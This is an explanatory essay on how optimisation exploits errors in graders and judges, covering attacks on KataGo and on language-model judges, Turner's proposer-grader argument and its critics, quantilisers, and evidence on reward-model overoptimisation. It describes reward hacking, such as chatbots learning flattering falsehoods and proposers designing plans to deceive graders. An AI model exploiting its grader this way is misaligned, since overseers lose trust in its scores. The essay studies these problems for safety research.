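Go should be one of the easier domains in which to build a robust system. The attacker can only place stones or pass, and the defender is far better than any human at ordinary play. A language model must handle any text someone sends it, and often no exact rule determines whether its answer was good.

An outsider can also remove one of the main protections of best-of-n selection, the rarity of the answers that the reward model overrates. In the four-answer example, best-of-4 returns the flattering falsehood only 4 per cent of the time. But if the selector is ranking product descriptions, a seller who knows what the reward model overrates can submit a description of that kind. It will win every time, however few candidates there are, so capping n doesn't help. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it rejects a false proof regardless of who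 wrote it.

Training against an attacker seems to help language models much as it helped KataGo. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model and an attacking model against each other, then tested the language model with four attacks that adapt to their target. The attacks succeeded between 45 and 62 per cent of the time against the original model, and between 7 and 25 per cent of the time after training. The experiment measured attacks on a model's safety training, so it is only indirect evidence about models that act as judges.

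Filters that look for malicious instructions in text are closer to judges, since they score what an outsider has written. *AutoDojo* (2026) argues that retraining such a filter leaves the defender in a weak position, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest version. The most robust systems in its tests restricted where an AI agent could get the inputs for its actions, rather than relying on detecting malicious text.

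More reasoning at run time could make a judge harder or easier to fool. Suppose a judge gives nine independent verdicts on each answer and the majority decides. If each verdict on an ordinary answer has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. But an opponent can search for an answer on which each verdict has an 80 per cent chance of being wrong. On such an answer, the majority is wrong 98 per cent of the time, so the extra verdicts make the attack more reliable.

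If reasoning leads a language model to run a program or look up a source, it could help the model as reaching the capture in its search helps KataGo. If the model only reconsiders the same text, it may repeat its mistake. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly an attack's success rate falls as a judge reasons for longer, since Tseng and colleagues chose their definitions of robustness to apply to AI agents in general. The KataGo results suggest testing several attacks, including new ones trained against the judge at its highest reasoning setting.

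### Exploitable without being inconsistent

KataGo always ranks winning above losing, so none of its losses resembles a money pump. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, but this cycle of results involves no cycle in KataGo's ranking of outcomes. KataGo leaves its ring undefended because it wrongly estimates that another move is more likely to win.

A player can be perfectly consistent and still be as exploitable as the game allows. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who believes the opponent will play scissors maximises expected utility by always playing rock. An opponent who always plays paper will win every round, so the player's exploitability is 1. The only policy with zero exploitability plays each move a third of the time, but maximising expected utility never requires a player to randomise.

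## The dispute over building an AI as a proposer and a grader

KataGo lost because an outside opponent searched for its misjudgements. In a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argues that some designs for advanced AI would build such an opponent into the system. The essays concern an AI with two parts, a *proposer* that generates plans and a *grader* that scores them. For example, designers who want diamonds would train the grader to estimate how many diamonds a plan would produce, and train the proposer to seek the plan with the highest grade.

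Turner's argument against this design has four steps.

1. A proposer that wants the highest grade wants whatever produces it. A plan that makes many diamonds will do, but a plan that the grader wrongly expects to make even more is better.
2. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps and 10²⁰ plans of twenty.
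3. Nobody can build a grader that is right about all of them.
4. As the search gets stronger, the proposer will therefore find a plan that the grader badly overrates, and will prefer it to every honest plan.

Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. These figures are his personal judgements. He also thinks the difficulty has little to do with the complexity of human values, because a grader for planting flowers would fail in the same way.

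The argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, not the use of scores in training. (Turner had argued separately that a network trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal.) The argument applies only partly to best-of-n selection. The chatbot that writes the candidates isn't trying to fool the reward model, but the program still returns an overrated answer whenever it scores highest.

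### An agent that holds the value itself

Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about diamonds, not about the grades of diamond-making plans. He compares a son who wants his mother to judge that he works hard with a son who wants to work hard. They behave alike while they are young. As the first becomes cleverer, he learns what sways his mother's judgement and looks for plans that exploit it. The second has no reason to look for such plans, because fooling his mother would not help him work hard.

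Turner describes a value as a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in some situations. A fondness for sweets might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet in view or planning to get some when hungry. Someone who lost one of these habits would still be fond of sweets. Turner concludes that values can be imperfect without causing disaster, whereas a grader under strong search has to be right about every plan.

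An agent of this kind could also avoid fooling itself. If it considers searching through plans that involve simulating a manipulative superintelligence, it can predict that the search would probably mislead it and produce fewer diamonds, so it doesn't start. Turner accepts that the agent could still make mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagined the hard-working son asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the son would have made the error by accident rather than sought it out.

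### The replies

Some critics denied that a grader had any alternative. Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that any useful agent must internally do something equivalent to optimising against a grader. Turner answered that an agent can use a grader without wanting high grades. For example, a person choosing between a few plans for a free afternoon may grade them by how fun they seem, but wants to have fun. They would be optimising the grader only if they would happily choose a plan that merely *seemed* the most fun. Gillen accepted that he had misunderstood and withdrew the objection.

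Another commenter doubted that long plans and open-ended tasks make the problem worse. If the grader only ranks plans the agent is considering, the commenter argued, the scope for fooling it seems unrelated to how open-ended the task is or whether the agent does anything dangerous. Turner replied that more can happen in an open-ended setting, which makes it harder to grade every possibility correctly. The commenter also pointed out that planning may work well, in which case people would build planners anyway and researchers would need to make them safe.

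Steven Byrnes denied that every grader is too fragile. He thinks Turner's objection applies to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader that compared each plan with a billion known patterns could still work if it lost a few of them. Turner had already considered improving the grader and the proposer together. He thinks the common assumption that judging a plan is easier than inventing one fails when the proposer knows how the grader works and designs the plan to deceive it.

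Byrnes also argued that Turner's alternative only hides the conflict. An AI may come to value diamonds as *it* understands them, which may not be what its programmer meant. To the programmer, the AI's clever new way of making "diamonds" then looks just like an exploited error.

Rohin Shah developed this objection furthest. He accepted that a planner may choose plans because of errors in its grader, but denied that learned values avoid the danger. If the trainers once mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for producing it, the AI may learn to value pictures. If they reward it for thinking of pretty, transparent rocks, it may end up covering the world in clear quartz. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the proposer can't exploit its errors.

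Charles Foster, another commenter, defended Turner by separating how an agent makes decisions from how its developers train it. Training can go wrong under either design, because a grader can turn out different from the one the developers wanted, just as a value can. In Foster's view, the proposer-grader design has this problem and also has a proposer that searches for the grader's faults. Shah replied that a comparison of the two designs has to cover both decision-making and training, because the problems a grader causes in an agent's decisions reappear in slightly different form when developers try to instil values. When another commenter suggested that two sources of error must be worse than one, Shah answered that it depends on how large the errors are.

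Shah's objection shows that the story of the two sons makes an unfair comparison, because the mother's judgement has errors but the desire to work hard is already correct. Turner proposes producing such a desire in an AI by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects diamonds, but he admits that this method leaves open questions. Until somebody shows that it produces the intended value, we can't assume that errors in learned values are less serious than errors in graders.

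### Finding errors without looking for them

Wei Dai asked how much protection an agent gets from not wanting to be fooled. People don't search through all possible plans or want false beliefs, yet they invent cults and harmful ideologies. An AI that thought as much as a whole society might come across such ideas as often as a society does. Turner said this argument had raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but maintained that an agent that tries to avoid them will do better than one that looks for them.

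The optimiser's curse supports Dai's worry, because it occurs even when an agent has no wish to exploit errors. The robot planner described earlier compares 1,000 plans, one of which its world model badly overrates. It chooses that plan every time, even if its goal is exactly right. An agent that truly valued diamonds would make the same mistake if it compared those plans with the same model.

Much of the safety of Turner's agent would therefore come from how it searches. He sketched a program for such an agent that starts with an empty plan, samples five changes from a learned model and accepts the first one predicted to produce more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The program also predicts the effects of its own planning, which is meant to help it avoid misleading searches. But it still compares options using a learned estimate, and each accepted change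 can add a new error. Shah made the related point that when an agent considers only two or three plans, that short list is safe only if the process that produced it is safe.

Dai also raised the concern that an AI that holds back from searching all plans may lose to a competitor that searches them all. Turner thinks the reverse is more likely, because an agent that searches all plans wastes effort on defending its judgement against its own search.

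### The case for keeping the objective separate

When the grader is a separate reward model, engineers can test it on thousands of answers without running the chatbot, and replace it without retraining the chatbot. If the developers in our four-answer example discover that the reward model overrates the flattering falsehood, they can correct that answer's score. A best-of-n selector will then stop favouring the falsehood from the next request, whereas a chatbot trained against the old scores would need retraining.

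Engineers can also adjust the search separately by capping the number of candidates, excluding plans unlike those in the training data or adding a verifier. Nobody yet knows how to reliably adjust values separately when they are spread through a network's weights.

However, a separate objective may still be unreadable. People can read X's published weights, but not the network that predicts users' reactions or a typical reward model. Tests can also miss important faults. Lai and colleagues found that two judges with nearly identical benchmark scores produced very different chatbots. Even a simple, readable objective can leave something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of caring about education but measuring test scores. He suggests that the harm from maximising such proxies is a problem for applying decision theory.

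Separating the proposer from the grader also helps less if the proposer has aims of its own. Inspecting the grader shows what the program selects for, but not why the proposer offered the candidates it did.

### Does amortised optimisation make AI safer?

Beren Millidge reaches a conclusion close to Turner's by distinguishing direct from amortised optimisation. With enough computing time, a direct optimiser can behave in ways completely unlike its past behaviour. Millidge argues that the safety of a direct optimiser with unlimited power depends entirely on the reward function. An amortised system generalises from its training, so developers can also influence it by choosing its training data.

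Millidge argues that extra computing power could make an amortised system safer. Such a system learns a distribution over solutions from its data. If dangerous behaviour is very unlikely under that distribution, learning the distribution more accurately will make the behaviour rarer. The main remaining risk is that the network generalises wrongly. He also expects sudden jumps in ability to be less likely, and thinks developers could in principle predict, before releasing the system, how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

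Readers of his essay disputed these claims. One observed that nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations, so a trend measured on familiar data may not predict behaviour elsewhere. Another pointed out that in reinforcement learning, extra computing power usually gives the system more experience. The system then tries more solutions, including those a direct optimiser would have found, and learns to repeat the ones that score well. Training against a reward model works this way, so a chatbot can learn to give the flattering falsehood without comparing answers when it runs.

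Millidge acknowledged that an amortised system may learn to perform direct optimisation inside its network. He thought this would be difficult within a single pass through the networks of the time, but possible across several passes if the system could write notes to itself. Reasoning models now write out and compare alternatives before they answer, so current systems fit less clearly into one category or the other. He expected advanced AI to combine both kinds of optimisation but rely mostly on amortisation.

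A little search completely defeated the first attack on KataGo, so search is not always dangerous. Millidge's warning applies when the search ends in a score that is wrong.

### Quantilisers

Developers can also keep the grader and limit how hard the system optimises against it. The best-known proposal is Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, gives the example of a maximiser that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

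A quantiliser starts from a base policy, ranks that policy's actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the best tenth of what the base policy would do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. The quantiliser never chooses an action more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does:

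Q(a) ≤ base(a) / q

Suppose c(a) is the amount by which the score overstates the value of an action, counted as zero if it doesn't. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

average overstatement under the quantiliser ≤ average overstatement under the base policy / q

In the four-answer example, the grader overrates only the flattering falsehood, by 1. The base policy gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, so the average overstatement under the base policy is 0.01. The quantiliser's average true value must therefore be at least its average score minus 0.01/q.

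| q | Chance of the falsehood | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 1% | 0.427 | 0.417 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.602 |
| 0.15 | 7% | 0.813 | 0.747 | 0.840 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0.840 | 0.640 | 0.720 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The quantiliser's best result is 0.840, compared with 0.741 for best-of-n at its best n. Best-of-n favours the very top of the ranking, while a quantiliser treats everything above its threshold alike. At q = 0.15, it multiplies the probabilities of the good answer and the falsehood by the same factor, 6.7. But that setting works so well because it exactly matches the combined share of those two answers, which a developer wouldn't know in advance.

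Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when the designers know only how much harm the base policy does on average. A strategy that multiplies the probability of some action by more than 1/q could do more harm than the guarantee allows, since all the harm might come from that action.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee needs a base policy that is already fairly safe. If one in 10,000 of the base policy's actions is catastrophic, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 may choose a catastrophic action up to 10 per cent of the time. Turner asks which base policy anyone would use for an AI that plans in the real world. Choosing at random from the top fraction of all possible plans gives little protection, because many of those plans may be harmful. A base policy that imitates people is safer, but it almost never produces plans far beyond human ability. Getting such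 plans requires a very small q, which weakens the guarantee.

Underrating actions matters too, because if the score greatly underrates some, a small average error may hide large overestimates of others. Carey proves that when the errors have no limit in either direction, quantilisers have no guarantee, although pure imitation still does. When the score can underrate actions without limit but overrate them by at most a fixed amount, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

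A quantiliser that acts repeatedly can also drift a long way from its base policy. With q = 0.15 at each of ten steps, a sequence can become up to (1/0.15)¹⁰, or about 170 million, times as likely as under the base policy. Applying the limit to whole sequences avoids this, but the system must then sample and judge complete plans. How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. A rough version is easy for a chatbot's single answers, because the system can draw 100 answers and pick one at random from the best 15.

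Experiments have given mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested agents in a small grid with up to four good squares worth 0.9 each. Another square appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. An ordinary learning agent spent almost all its time on the false square. A quantilising agent observed similar rewards but earned much more true reward, although its results varied more between runs. The best threshold depended on the number of good squares, so the designers needed to know something about the grid to choose it.

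Carey tested quantilisers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the true aim was to move forward and stay upright, and the fully optimised agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the optimised agents in all three tasks. Imitating the demonstrations is a fairer baseline. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

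Gillen proposed choosing q according to how reliable the learned objective is. An AI would estimate the likely error in its representation of its goal and optimise less strongly when the error might be large. This requires a trustworthy estimate of the error, including for plans unlike any in training. Gillen has since said that most of his writing from before mid-2023 doesn't represent his current views on how difficult alignment is.

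### Evidence from existing systems

Gao and colleagues' curves rise and then fall as optimisation gets stronger, as Turner's argument predicts. But milder selection doesn't always lead to a decline. Gui and colleagues found none in most of their tests with up to 32 answers per prompt.

Graders do improve, as Byrnes expected. Larger reward models allowed answer quality to reach higher peaks, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models reduces overoptimisation. But strengthening the proposer may still be cheaper than improving the grader, because computing time usually costs less than human judgement. A developer who samples ten times as many answers needs roughly ten times as many human comparisons to support the extra selection, under the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived.

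Keeping a system to answers that its grader can judge reliably can also make those answers worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a training method with an adjustable limit of this kind on two models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Stricter limits kept the reward model more accurate on the chatbot's answers, and the method helped most when the reward model was weak. But when the limit was too strict, the chatbot's answers won fewer comparisons.

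AlphaProof shows that a grader can stay reliable under enormous amounts of search when a fixed rule decides every case. Turner's claim is about real-world plans that the designers couldn't have specified themselves, and no proof checker exists for such plans.

All these systems are far weaker than the ones Turner has in mind. A chatbot that writes 1,000 answers finds the reward model's errors by chance. Turner's proposer would understand how its grader works and design a plan to deceive it, so it might need to consider only a few plans. The attacks on KataGo are closer to Turner's case, because the attacker trained to exploit one program, and new attackers still beat it after nine rounds of defensive training. The curves also can't show whether Turner's alternative is safer, because nobody has built an agent known to hold a chosen value and measured what happens as it searches harder.
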